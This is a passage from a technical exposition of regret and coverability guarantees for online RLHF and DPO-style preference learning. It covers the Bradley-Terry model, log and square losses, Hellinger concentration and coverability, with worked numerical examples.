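# Online learning from preference feedback for language model alignment: regret and coverability guarantees

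## The learning problem: asking for comparisons round by round

Preference training teaches a language model that can already write fluent text which of its possible answers people like better. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person (or another model standing in for one) picks the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the model that wrote them to make responses like the winner more likely. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because annotators find comparisons easier to give, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*.

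In the older approach, the developer gathers all the comparisons before training the model. Online learning alternates between the two steps, so a model trained on the first thousand comparisons might write the responses for the next thousand. This gives the learner some control over its own data. If the model never writes a certain kind of response, people can't indicate that they prefer it. Since about 2020, theorists have proved bounds on how many comparisons such a learner needs before its model comes close to the best one available, and on how far its responses fall short of that model's in total during learning.

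Formally, a prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution and the model answers with a response y. The theory describes the model only by its policy π, which gives each response a probability π(y | x). The model's architecture matters only because it limits which policies the learner can reach. The set of reachable policies is the policy class Π. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, but usually after fine-tuning on example answers.

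### From hidden rewards to observed preferences

Most of the theory assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is, which the learner never observes. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links this number to the labels:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the better response wins 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88%, and a difference of 5 raises it to more than 99%.

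The labels carry information only about differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so the absolute level cannot be determined from any amount of data. By convention, the smallest reward is 0 and the largest is R_max. Some papers, including *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026), set R_max = 1. This is more than a choice of units, because σ has a fixed scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst possible response still beats the best one 27% of the time.

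Noise in the labels can help a learner identify the better policy. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies. One earns a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, and the other always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the average reward. But if labellers always picked the response with the higher reward, the first policy would win only 10% of the comparisons, and a learner that trusted win rates would choose the wrong one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, where labels are noisy, the first policy wins about 52% of the time, because a rare large advantage outweighs a frequent tiny disadvantage.

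The Bradley-Terry model rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), because no reward function fits them. Wu et al. and Wang et al. also prove results for a general preference model, which drops the reward and lets each pair have its own win probability. The XPO algorithm and its private version both assume Bradley-Terry.

### The objective and the weight β

A learner that maximised reward alone could end up a long way from the model it started with. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

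J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where x comes from the prompt distribution and y from π. The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. Many papers write η for 1/β, so that a large η means a weak penalty.

If the learner knew the reward, it could write down the best policy at once:

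π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. The formula takes the reference policy and multiplies the odds of good responses. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a poor one with reward 0, and suppose π_ref writes the good one 1% of the time. With β = 1 the odds of the good response grow by a factor of e, and π⋆ writes it 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.1 they grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and π⋆ writes it 99.6% of the time.

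A large β keeps the model close to the reference model whatever the labellers prefer, while a small β lets it move to responses that the reference model almost never produces. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), which introduced XPO, concentrates on small β so that the model can find novel behaviour. A small β also makes J_β a reasonable approximation to expected reward. If a policy comes within ε of the best J_β, its expected reward falls short of that of any other policy π by at most ε + β · KL(π, π_ref), and the second term shrinks with β as long as KL(π, π_ref) is finite.

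The reward used in training may be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies training that maximises a proxy for the true reward. The gap between ideal and proxy alignment grows exponentially in the size of the reward error and in 1/β. Regret theory mostly assumes that the labellers' reward is the true one, so in the theory a small β only makes the learning problem harder. In practice, a small β also makes errors in the reward more harmful.

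### Offline and online protocols

In the offline protocol, the learner receives a fixed dataset of n labelled pairs. For each prompt, both responses come from π_ref, and a labeller marks one as better. The learner fits a policy to this dataset without collecting any more comparisons.

The online protocol runs for T rounds. In round t:

1. A prompt arrives from the fixed distribution.
2. The learner generates two responses, at least one of them from its current policy π_t.
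3. A labeller reports which response is better, with Bradley-Terry probabilities.
4. The learner adds the labelled pair to its data, refits on everything gathered so far, and so obtains the policy for the next round.

The learner does not choose the prompts, so it influences the data only through step 2. The penalty in J_β stays tied to the original π_ref, as Kang (2026) makes explicit in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Each update starts again from the same reference model, so the learner cannot avoid the penalty by drifting a little every round.

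Updating a large model after every label would be impractical. Xie and colleagues ran their experiments in three rounds, with a large batch of pairs in each, and they state that their guarantees still hold under this kind of batching. The labeller may be a paid annotator or a stronger model. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026), which presents the private version of XPO, instead describes a user who asks a question, sees two answers and chooses one, as ChatGPT users sometimes do.

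Theorems for the two protocols sometimes bound different quantities. Weng and colleagues bound plain expected reward in the offline case and J_β in the online case, following the best earlier result for each. They note that one kind of bound often converts into the other under certain conditions.

### Regret, and what it implies for the final model

The suboptimality gap of a policy π is J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π), the amount by which it falls short of the best policy. Regret adds up the gaps of all the policies used along the way:

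Reg(T) = [J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π_1)] + … + [J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π_T)].

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons the learner needs to return a policy with gap at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It counts every comparison equally, whereas regret increases more in rounds where the learner uses a worse policy.

A developer who plans to train first and deploy later cares about the final gap and may wonder why regret matters. The answer is a short piece of arithmetic. The smallest of T numbers cannot exceed their average, so

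smallest gap among π_1, …, π_T ≤ Reg(T)/T.

If a learner returns its best iterate, a regret bound therefore also bounds the returned policy's gap from optimal. If regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the gap is at most C√T/T = C/√T. With C = 5, regret is at most 500 after 10,000 rounds, and the returned policy is within 0.05 of optimal. After 40,000 rounds, regret may have reached 1,000, but the gap is at most 0.025. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and reaching error ε takes about C²/ε² comparisons.

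XPO returns the best iterate, but the learner cannot observe J_β and so does not know which one that is. Xie and colleagues suggest finding it with validation data. Returning an iterate picked uniformly at random takes less work, and its expected gap is exactly the average gap across iterates.

A good final policy does not guarantee low regret. A learner could spend all T rounds on terrible but informative responses, incurring enormous regret, and still return an excellent policy at the end. For learners that first explore and then commit to one option, however, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that regret is at most the number of exploratory comparisons plus a constant, provided that each round adds at most 1 to the regret and the learner commits to the wrong option with probability at most 1/T.

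The gap in J_β is also a strict measure. It equals β times the KL divergence of π from π⋆, averaged over prompts, so it reaches zero only when the learner matches the entire distribution π⋆, including the probabilities of mediocre responses. Kang argues that many applications need only the top-ranked response, and defines a "temperature-zero" regret that penalizes only errors in choosing that response.

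### Whose responses the learner pays for

Each round involves two responses, and theorists disagree about whether both should count toward regret. The older convention comes from dueling bandits, a problem that Yue and Joachims studied in 2009 and from which much of this field grew. The problem has K options and no prompts or text. In each round, the learner picks two options and finds out which one wins. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the common definition of regret for this setting: the probability that the best option beats each chosen option, minus one half, averaged over the two choices. A stricter variant uses the larger of the two values instead of their average, and a laxer one uses the smaller. Under the usual definition, a round has zero regret only if the learner compares the best option with itself, which gives it no information.

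Preference-based reinforcement learning adopted this convention. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) averages the reward gaps of the two policies that produced the pair, and shows that, for suitably bounded rewards, this average differs only by constant factors from a version written in preference probabilities. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) adds the two policies' preference gaps.

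In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy π_t and the other from π_ref, but its analysis counts only the loss from π_t. Wu and colleagues do the same. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does too, but it measures the loss in preference probability against the reference.

The choice of convention affects how regret grows. In the earlier example of a prompt with two responses and β = 0.1, the best policy scores J_β = 0.54 (an expected reward of 0.996 minus a penalty of 0.456), while π_ref scores 0.01. A dueling-style average in J_β would add half of that 0.53 gap to the regret in every round, simply because one response comes from the reference model. This adds about 2,650 over 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T, however well π_t performs. Under the XPO convention, the same run can have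 regret of order √T.

The right convention depends on who reads the responses. If paid annotators read them, a weak comparison response harms nobody, and leaving it out of the regret is sensible. If the labeller is a user with a real question, as in the setting Weng and colleagues describe, half of what that user reads comes from the old model, and XPO-style regret doesn't count that half. The bound on the returned policy is the same under both conventions, and for XPO it is the result Xie and colleagues state as their theorem.

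### What the theorems assume

Besides Bradley-Terry, two assumptions recur. The first, realizability, requires that the best policy π⋆ belongs to the class Π. Because π⋆ is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), this means Π must be able to express the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. For a language model, Π would contain the policies given by every setting of one architecture's weights, and nobody can check whether π⋆ is among them. Weng and colleagues observe that the proofs still work if the closest policy in Π is slightly off, but the final bound grows by a term that depends on how far off it is.

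Most theorems assume Π is finite, and their bounds grow with log|Π|. For infinite classes, a covering argument replaces |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate all the others. When the log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to normalisation, the logarithm of this number is roughly d. If d were the billions of weights in a real network, the bounds would be too large to be informative at any realistic T, so they are more useful for showing how error scales than for predicting its size.

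The second assumption is a bound on how far any policy in the class strays from the reference. For every π in Π, every prompt and every response,

|β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))| ≤ V_max.

The quantity between the bars acts as the reward that a policy implicitly assigns to a response, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) builds its training loss on this idea. For π⋆ it equals r(x, y) minus a constant that depends on the prompt, and it always lies between −R_max and R_max, so a V_max close to R_max is reasonable. Xie and colleagues add that a developer can measure and control V_max. The assumption alone permits huge changes in probability. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy can make a response 22,000 times likelier than π_ref does. The XPO bound therefore relies on coverability, a separate measure of how hard exploration is.

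### Whole responses or single tokens

Theorists formalise text generation in two ways. In a contextual bandit, the prompt is the context and the whole response is a single action. In a token-level decision process, each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and a response of H tokens takes H steps. For language models, both formulations give the same J_β, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use the bandit. Xie and colleagues use the decision process and prove their theorem for any problem with a random starting state and deterministic steps, which includes the bandit as the case H = 1.

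The step-by-step view connects the subject to an older literature on robots and games, where the learner compares whole trajectories of states and actions. Xu and colleagues gave the first guarantees for a finite number of comparisons. They bounded sample complexity rather than regret, and counted comparisons separately from steps in the environment because human judgements cost more. Given a simulator and a transitivity condition on preferences, about H²SA/ε² comparisons suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. Pacchiano and colleagues proved regret bounds of order √T for rewards linear in d known features of the trajectory. Chen and colleagues extended the √T rate to general function classes, with a bound that also depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of queries can keep producing answers the learner could not predict from earlier ones.

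None of this carries over directly to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten-token responses give about 10^47 states, so a bound proportional to the number of states S is too large to be useful. Assuming that rewards are linear in known features avoids the dependence on S, but it describes poorly what people like in a text. The method of Chen and colleagues requires neither a small number of states nor linear rewards, but it must maintain a set of all the models consistent with the data and search it for the most informative pair of policies. Xie and colleagues consider the method infeasible to implement as written.

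## Loss functions that fit a policy to comparisons

At the end of every round, the online learner refits its policy to all the labels it has. This requires a loss function, which takes a candidate policy and a list of labelled pairs and returns a number that is lower for a better fit. DPO and XPO both use log loss, and minimising log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation. Square loss is the main alternative, and theorists use it mostly when some of the labels may be false.

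### Fitting a reward first

The older method keeps the reward and the policy apart. The developer trains a second network, r_φ, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this network gives the observed winner y_w a probability σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) of beating the loser y_l. Maximum likelihood picks the network that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimising

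Σ −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

over the labelled pairs. This is logistic regression on reward differences. A pair costs 0.69 if the network thinks the two responses equally good, almost nothing if it was nearly certain of the actual winner, and a lot if it was nearly certain of the loser.

The developer then has to turn the reward into a policy, usually by reinforcement learning on J_β with r_φ in place of the true reward. The model has to generate text throughout this training. The formula for π⋆ gives the best policy directly from the reward, but it is hard to use because its normaliser Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and even estimating that sum takes a lot of computation.

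### The policy as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around Z(x) by using the formula in the other direction, from policy to reward. Take logarithms of π⋆ = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, multiply by β and rearrange:

β log(π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V⋆(x), where V⋆(x) = β log Z(x).

Anyone who has both models can compute the left side for a given response. The right side is the true reward minus an offset, V⋆(x), which depends only on the prompt and is the highest value of J_β that any policy can reach on that prompt. In the earlier example (two responses with rewards 1 and 0, of which π_ref writes the good one 1% of the time, and β = 0.1), V⋆ is 0.54, so the left side is 0.46 for the good response and −0.54 for the poor one. These values differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

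Since Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences, the offset never matters. For any policy π, write

f_π(x, y, y′) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)).

For π⋆, both terms contain the same −V⋆(x), which cancels, so f_π⋆ = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) and the true probability that y beats y′ is σ(f_π⋆). Putting f_π where the reward model's difference used to be gives the DPO loss:

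L(π) = Σ −log σ(f_π(x, y_w, y_l)).

The learner fits the policy directly, without a second network or reinforcement learning. The loss has no separate penalty term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the KL constraint enters it through π_ref.

This change of variables loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to an offset for each prompt. If the learner can choose any policy, DPO therefore gives the same answer as fitting a reward and then maximising J_β perfectly. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the two-stage method at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

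Xie and colleagues prove the same identity token by token. V⋆ of a partial text is the best value of J_β still attainable from there. For each token, β times the log-ratio between π⋆ and π_ref equals the token's reward, plus V⋆ of the text after the token, minus V⋆ of the text before it. Summing over the response cancels every intermediate V⋆ and leaves the total reward minus V⋆ of the prompt. This works only if each token leads to exactly one next text. If something random happens partway through, such as an unpredictable user reply, the values no longer cancel for each individual response, and Xie and colleagues think the DPO loss would need to change.

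### One pair, with numbers

In the same pair of responses as before, the good one wins 73% of comparisons. The table shows the log loss of four policies on this pair, for each possible label and on average.

| How often the policy writes the good response | f_π | Predicted chance that it wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (π_ref) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
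| 50% | 0.46 | 61% | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 99.6% (π⋆) | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| all but once in 10^11 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

On a single comparison won by the good response, the last policy has the lowest loss. Over many comparisons, π⋆ has the lowest average loss, because the last policy has a high loss on the 27% of labels that favor the poor response. A reader could hardly tell samples from these two policies apart, but their losses differ clearly because, at β = 0.1, the implicit reward depends on how rare the poor response is, even when it is already very rare.

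The gradient also shows why the fit settles at π⋆. Each label raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight equal to β times the probability that the current policy gave to the opposite result. At π⋆, the good response wins 73% of the time with weight 0.27β and loses 27% of the time with weight 0.73β, so the two effects cancel on average. Without the weights, its log-probability would keep rising because it wins more often than it loses. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version of the method could make the model degenerate.

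### What a low log loss guarantees

A policy with a low loss on the observed labels might still have the wrong probabilities, either by luck or because the learner asked unhelpful questions. Theorists measure the error with the squared Hellinger distance. If the true chance of a win is q and the policy predicts p, it is

D_H² = (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

The squared Hellinger distance D_H² is zero when p = q and never more than 2. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for a label with two outcomes, (p − q)² ≤ D_H² ≤ KL, where KL is the divergence of the predicted label distribution from the true one. For π_ref in the table, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.73, the three values are 0.053, 0.057 and 0.111. The KL value is the average excess log loss, which is the gap between 0.69 and 0.58 in the right-hand column.

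The guarantee, in the form that Xie and colleagues prove, covers all policies in a finite class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every π in Π satisfies

Σ_i E_i[D_H²(π, π⋆)] ≤ L(π) − L(π⋆) + 2 log(|Π|/δ).

The sum runs over the rounds so far. E_i is an average over the prompts and response pairs possible in round i, given the earlier rounds, and D_H² compares the label probabilities that π and π⋆ assign to the pair. The right side is the excess log loss on the observed labels, plus a term that depends on the size of the class.

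If the learner minimises the log loss and π⋆ is in Π, the excess is zero or negative, and the summed error stays below 2 log(|Π|/δ) however many rounds there are. With a million policies and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 37. After 10,000 comparisons, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.0037, which means the root-mean-square error in the predicted win probabilities is at most about 6 percentage points. After 40,000 comparisons, it is at most about 3 points. XPO adds an exploration term to the log loss, so its excess can be positive, but the inequality still applies.

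The learner never observes a reward, but it can compute L(π) from only the labels and the probabilities under π and π_ref. The reward matters through the Bradley-Terry and realizability assumptions, which together ensure that the policy class contains a policy, π⋆, that predicts every label with its true probability. Maximum likelihood therefore has a correct policy to estimate.

### Why the learner may choose its questions as it goes

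This is an old result for data collected in advance, with pairs drawn independently from the same distribution. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), a paper on offline preference training, states it as an average squared Hellinger error of at most 2 log(|P|/δ)/n after n samples, where P is a class of candidate distributions, and traces it to work from the 1990s and 2000s. In online learning the pairs are not independent, because each one depends on the answers to earlier pairs.

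Dependence of this kind can bias simple averages. For example, a learner that stops testing a type of response once that type loses twice in a row will, on average, underestimate how often it wins. The log-loss guarantee still holds because its proof never compares one round with another.

1. Fix one policy π. After each label, take the probability that π gave to that label, divide it by the probability that π⋆ gave to it, and take the square root.
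2. Average this root over the possible labels, which follow π⋆'s probabilities. The result is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)), which equals 1 − D_H²/2. Averaging over the prompts and pairs that could have come up gives 1 minus half of that round's expected D_H².
3. Divide each round's root by this average, and multiply the results over all rounds so far. Whatever has happened up to now, the next factor has an average of 1, so the expected value of the product stays at 1. A process like this is a martingale.
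4. A non-negative quantity with mean 1 exceeds |Π|/δ with probability at most δ/|Π|. Adding up over all the policies, the chance that any of their products does so is at most δ.
5. Take logarithms. The roots contribute minus half the excess log loss, and the averages contribute at least half the summed D_H², because −log(1 − u) ≥ u. Doubling both sides gives the inequality.

Only step 2 relies on how the labels are generated. It requires each label to follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities given the pair and the history. The learner may pick its policy by any rule, as long as it does so before seeing the label. The condition is violated if a developer discards comparisons after seeing surprising labels, or if an annotator's preferences change with the questions.

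Most concentration inequalities need bounded quantities, but a likelihood ratio can be enormous. The square root in step 1 also solves this problem when the class is finite, because the root's average can't exceed 1. *PASTA* (2025), which studies how to learn from past sales which set of products to offer, identifies unbounded ratios as the key difficulty in its own Hellinger guarantee for maximum likelihood and handles them by smoothing.

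Reinforcement learning theorists had this tool before anyone applied it to language models. *FLAMBE* (2020) uses a version for policies that depend on earlier data, in a setting where the learner fits a model of how its environment changes from step to step. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a variant for a learner that outputs a predicted probability before each label arrives. The learner's summed Hellinger error is at most its log-loss regret plus 2 log(1/δ). Log-loss regret is the total log loss of the learner's predictions minus that of the best model in the class. Averaging the predictions of all the policies, with more weight on those that have predicted well, keeps this regret below log|Π|.

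That variant controls errors on the pairs the learner is about to ask about, whereas the XPO version controls the current policy's errors on pairs like those already in the data. XPO doesn't use the variant, though its guarantee seems more useful, because XPO needs a single policy that can write the next response, and an average of many policies' label predictions usually doesn't correspond to any policy in Π. Its analysis therefore starts from accuracy on old pairs and needs coverability to extend this to new ones.

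### Square loss on ±1 labels

The alternative treats the label as a number. Let w = +1 if the first response wins and −1 if it loses. Its mean is σ(f_π⋆) − (1 − σ(f_π⋆)) = 2σ(f_π⋆) − 1, so the learner can fit a policy by ordinary least squares:

L_sq(π) = Σ (h_π − w)², where h_π = 2σ(f_π) − 1.

In the table's example, the average square loss is 1.00 for π_ref, 0.79 for π⋆ and 0.98 for the overconfident policy in the last row. π⋆ again has the lowest loss. Square loss penalises confident mistakes less heavily than log loss does, so the overconfident policy does slightly better than π_ref here, although it does worse under log loss.

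Weng and colleagues give the matching guarantee. For true labels, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors, every policy satisfies

Σ_i E_i[(h_π − h_π⋆)²] ≲ L_sq(π) − L_sq(π⋆) + log(|Π|/δ).

This too holds when each question depends on earlier answers. In any round, the excess square loss of π over π⋆ has mean (h_π − h_π⋆)², because the noise in w averages out. Its variance is at most 16 times its mean, so a policy that is nearly right also has a nearly noiseless excess. Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for martingales that takes the variance into account, turns this into an error of order log(|Π|/δ)/n per round, where a cruder argument would give only 1/√n. (The pseudocode for SquareXPO, the version of XPO that Weng and colleagues build on square loss, subtracts the squared error from the quantity that the learner minimises. That would favour bad fits, and the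 analysis needs a plus sign.)

### Choosing between the two losses

With true labels, the two guarantees shrink at the same rate, but log loss is slightly better on lopsided pairs. Suppose a response truly wins 99% of the time and the policy predicts 99.9%. The squared difference in probability is 0.00008, but the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0047, nearly 60 times larger, so a bound on Hellinger distance rules out more mistakes of this kind. XPO's proof loses this advantage because it first replaces the squared Hellinger distance with the squared difference in probability.

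Log loss is also easier to minimise in at least one important case, when the log-probabilities of whole responses are linear in known features, up to normalisation. The DPO loss is then an ordinary logistic regression and therefore convex. For these policies, Xie and colleagues attribute the non-convexity of the XPO objective entirely to the exploration term. Square loss puts the same linear quantity through a sigmoid before squaring, and the result isn't convex.

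Square loss has the advantage when labels may be wrong, because it never exceeds 4. If a policy has f_π = 10 and the response loses, the log loss is 10, and at f_π = 20 it is 20. Weng and colleagues use the bound on square loss to control the effect of corrupted labels, and leave open whether log loss has a comparable guarantee. The V_max assumption also bounds log loss, since it keeps f_π within ±2V_max, but this bound is log(1 + e^(2V_max)), which is 2.13 when V_max = 1 and grows with V_max.

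The same ceiling makes square loss slow to correct a policy that is confidently wrong. At f_π = 10, the slope of the loss on a lost comparison is 1 under log loss and about 0.0004 under square loss. The small slope is desirable if the label was false, but if the label was true, gradient descent may barely correct the policy. The guarantee above does not rule this out, because it concerns policies that already have a low loss.

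Few experiments compare the losses directly. Weng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large offline on 1,442 safety comparisons, randomising the labels for privacy and adjusting each loss to account for the randomisation. The trained models beat the starting model in 61.5% of evaluation comparisons with log loss and 61.6% with square loss. Results varied by 2 to 3 percentage points between random seeds, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the losses. It also didn't test them on labels that hadn't been randomised.

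### From probabilities back to rewards

Both guarantees bound errors in win probability, while regret depends on errors in reward. Converting one into the other requires inverting the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at its ends. Increasing a reward difference from 1 to 2 raises the win probability by 15 percentage points, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises it by only 0.42 points, so the same error in reward has about 35 times less effect on the label probabilities.

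Xie and colleagues use the following inequality, in which x and y are just two numbers and no longer a prompt and a response. If |x| ≤ X and |y| ≤ Y, with Y ≥ 1, then

|x − y| ≤ 8(X + Y)e^(2Y) · |σ(x) − σ(y)|.

The proof has two cases, depending on the size of x. If |x| ≤ 2Y, the slope of the sigmoid between x and y is at least 1/(4e^(2Y)), so a small gap in probability means a small gap in reward. If |x| > 2Y, the slope near x may be almost zero, but σ(x) and σ(y) differ by at least 1/(8e^(2Y)), and |x − y| is at most X + Y.

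In the application, y is the true reward difference, so Y = R_max (or 1, if R_max is smaller), and x is the policy's own f_π, so X = 2V_max. Xie and colleagues use V_max, overlooking that f_π is a difference of two terms, but the correction changes only a constant. The range of the true rewards appears in the exponent, whereas the range of the fitted ones only multiplies the result. Including some very overconfident policies in the class therefore loosens the bound much less than a wide range of true rewards does, and the exponential factor from the true rewards carries through to the final regret bound. Splitting at Y + 1 instead of 2Y improves the exponent, giving 4e(X + Y)e^Y by the same argument.

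A simpler inequality, which Weng and colleagues use offline, assumes that both numbers lie within ±R and uses the slope at the edge of that range, which gives a factor of e^R + 2 + e^(−R). Applied to XPO, it would put V_max in the exponent, which makes the bound worse when V_max is much larger than R_max. For small ranges, the bound is much better. With R_max = V_max = 1, the first inequality has a factor of 177, and the simpler one, with R = 2, has a factor of 9.5. In the earlier example, 10,000 comparisons reduced the error in win probability to 6 percentage points. The factor of 177 then bounds the error in the reward difference at 10.8, which is uninformative because the fitted and true differences can't be more than 3 apart. The factor of 9.5 bounds it at 0.58.

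## Coverability, a measure of how hard exploration is

The log-loss guarantee covers pairs like those already in the data, but the next response comes from a new policy, which may often produce responses that earlier policies rarely produced. Suppose the squared error averages e² over responses drawn from some distribution μ. If a policy π never gives a response more than C times the probability that μ gives it, the squared error averages at most C·e² over responses drawn from π. Coverability is the smallest C for which a single μ satisfies this probability bound for every policy in the class.

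*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) introduced coverability for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards. The XPO paper (Xie and colleagues, 2024) extended it to preference feedback.

### The definition, and a simpler formula

Write τ for a prompt together with a response, and d^π(τ) for the probability that a random prompt answered by π produces τ. Then

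C_cov(Π) = inf over μ of the largest ratio d^π(τ)/μ(τ), taken over all π in Π and all τ.

μ can be any distribution over prompts and responses, even one that no policy in the class could produce, and the algorithm doesn't need it as an input. C_cov is 1 if all the policies are identical, and it is at most |Π| because an equal mixture of all the policies gives each τ at least 1/|Π| of the probability that any single policy gives it.

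When responses are discrete, as texts are, the infimum has an explicit value:

C_cov(Π) = Σ_τ max_π d^π(τ).

Xie and colleagues (2022) call the right side cumulative reachability and prove the equality as follows. If some μ keeps every ratio d^π(τ)/μ(τ) at most C, then max_π d^π(τ) ≤ C·μ(τ) for every τ, and summing over τ shows that the right side is at most C. Conversely, if μ is proportional to max_π d^π(τ), no ratio exceeds the right side, so this μ achieves the smallest possible C.

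Suppose there is one prompt and K policies, each of which always gives a different response. Each of these responses has a highest probability of 1, so C_cov = K. Now suppose that 100 policies each give a shared response 90% of the time and their own response the other 10%. The shared response contributes 0.9 and the 100 others contribute 0.1 each, so C_cov = 10.9. The overlap between the policies makes the class much easier to explore, although it still has 100 members. Adding mixtures of these policies to the class, even infinitely many, leaves C_cov at 10.9, because a mixture never gives a response a higher probability than the highest that any policy in the mixture gives it.

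With many prompts, C_cov is the average of the one-prompt values, so a larger variety of prompts doesn't by itself raise it, and a rare prompt with many possible answers adds little. If 1% of prompts have 100 possible answers and the rest have only one, C_cov is at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99.

### Coverage by the reference policy

An offline learner can't choose μ, so its guarantees depend on concentrability, the largest ratio for the distribution that produced the data. When the compared responses are sampled from π_ref, concentrability is the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes coverability as an intrinsic property of the problem and the policy class, and as a lower bound on concentrability for any data distribution.

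Coverability can be far smaller than concentrability. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, π_ref gives the better one a probability of one in a million, and the policy class includes a policy that almost always produces that response. Concentrability against π_ref is then about a million, but coverability is at most 2, because the highest probability that any policy gives each of the two responses is at most 1. A learner that deliberately tried both responses would soon find the better one, whereas a learner that only sampled from π_ref would need about a million rounds to sample it. Online DPO without an exploration term can also get stuck on a problem like this.

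### Why surprises run out

A small C_cov means that a good covering distribution exists, but the learner doesn't know it. Xie and colleagues (2022) found it somewhat surprising that existence is enough. Their proof uses a potential argument, which tracks how much probability the learner's past policies have placed on each response. For a single prompt, let m(y) be the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to response y, so that the m(y) add up to C_cov.

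1. Let N_t(y) be the sum of π_1(y), …, π_{t−1}(y), which is the expected number of times the learner has written y before round t. Call y unfamiliar as long as N_t(y) is less than m(y).
2. During the rounds in which y is unfamiliar, the learner's policies place a total probability of at most 2m(y) on it: less than m(y) before the last such round, and at most m(y) in that round. Summing over responses, the learner writes an unfamiliar response at most 2C_cov times in expectation, however long it runs.
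3. For a familiar response, π_t(y)/N_t(y) measures how strongly the new policy favours y compared with the past data. Each use of y increases N_t(y), so these ratios add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only as fast as log T. Weighting each ratio by π_t(y), which is at most m(y), and summing over rounds and responses gives a total of at most 4C_cov · log(T + 1).
4. Suppose errors never exceed 1, and let B bound the total squared error of each round's fit on all earlier responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the learner's errors on its own new responses add up to at most 2C_cov + 2√(C_cov · B · T · log(T + 1)).

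Over T rounds, the learner can therefore generate responses that its earlier data covers poorly at most about C_cov log T times, counting a partly covered response as a fraction. Some responses may never be well covered, but the bound still holds because the learner almost never generates them.

The total error in step 4 grows like √T, so the average error shrinks slowly. For the 100 policies with a shared response, the log-loss guarantee gives B ≈ 18.4 when errors are measured in win probability and δ = 0.01. Step 4 then bounds the average error at 0.86 after 10,000 comparisons, which is almost uninformative, and at 0.11 after a million. These constants are loose, since a sensible learner would do far better with only 100 policies to tell apart.

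The argument needs a bound on squared errors because, unlike signed errors, they can't cancel. A policy's errors could average to zero on the past data even if it overrated one response and underrated another by the same amount, and a new policy that wrote only the first response would then reveal a large error. The regret bound for XPO applies the same argument to pairs of responses.

### What coverability guarantees in ordinary reinforcement learning

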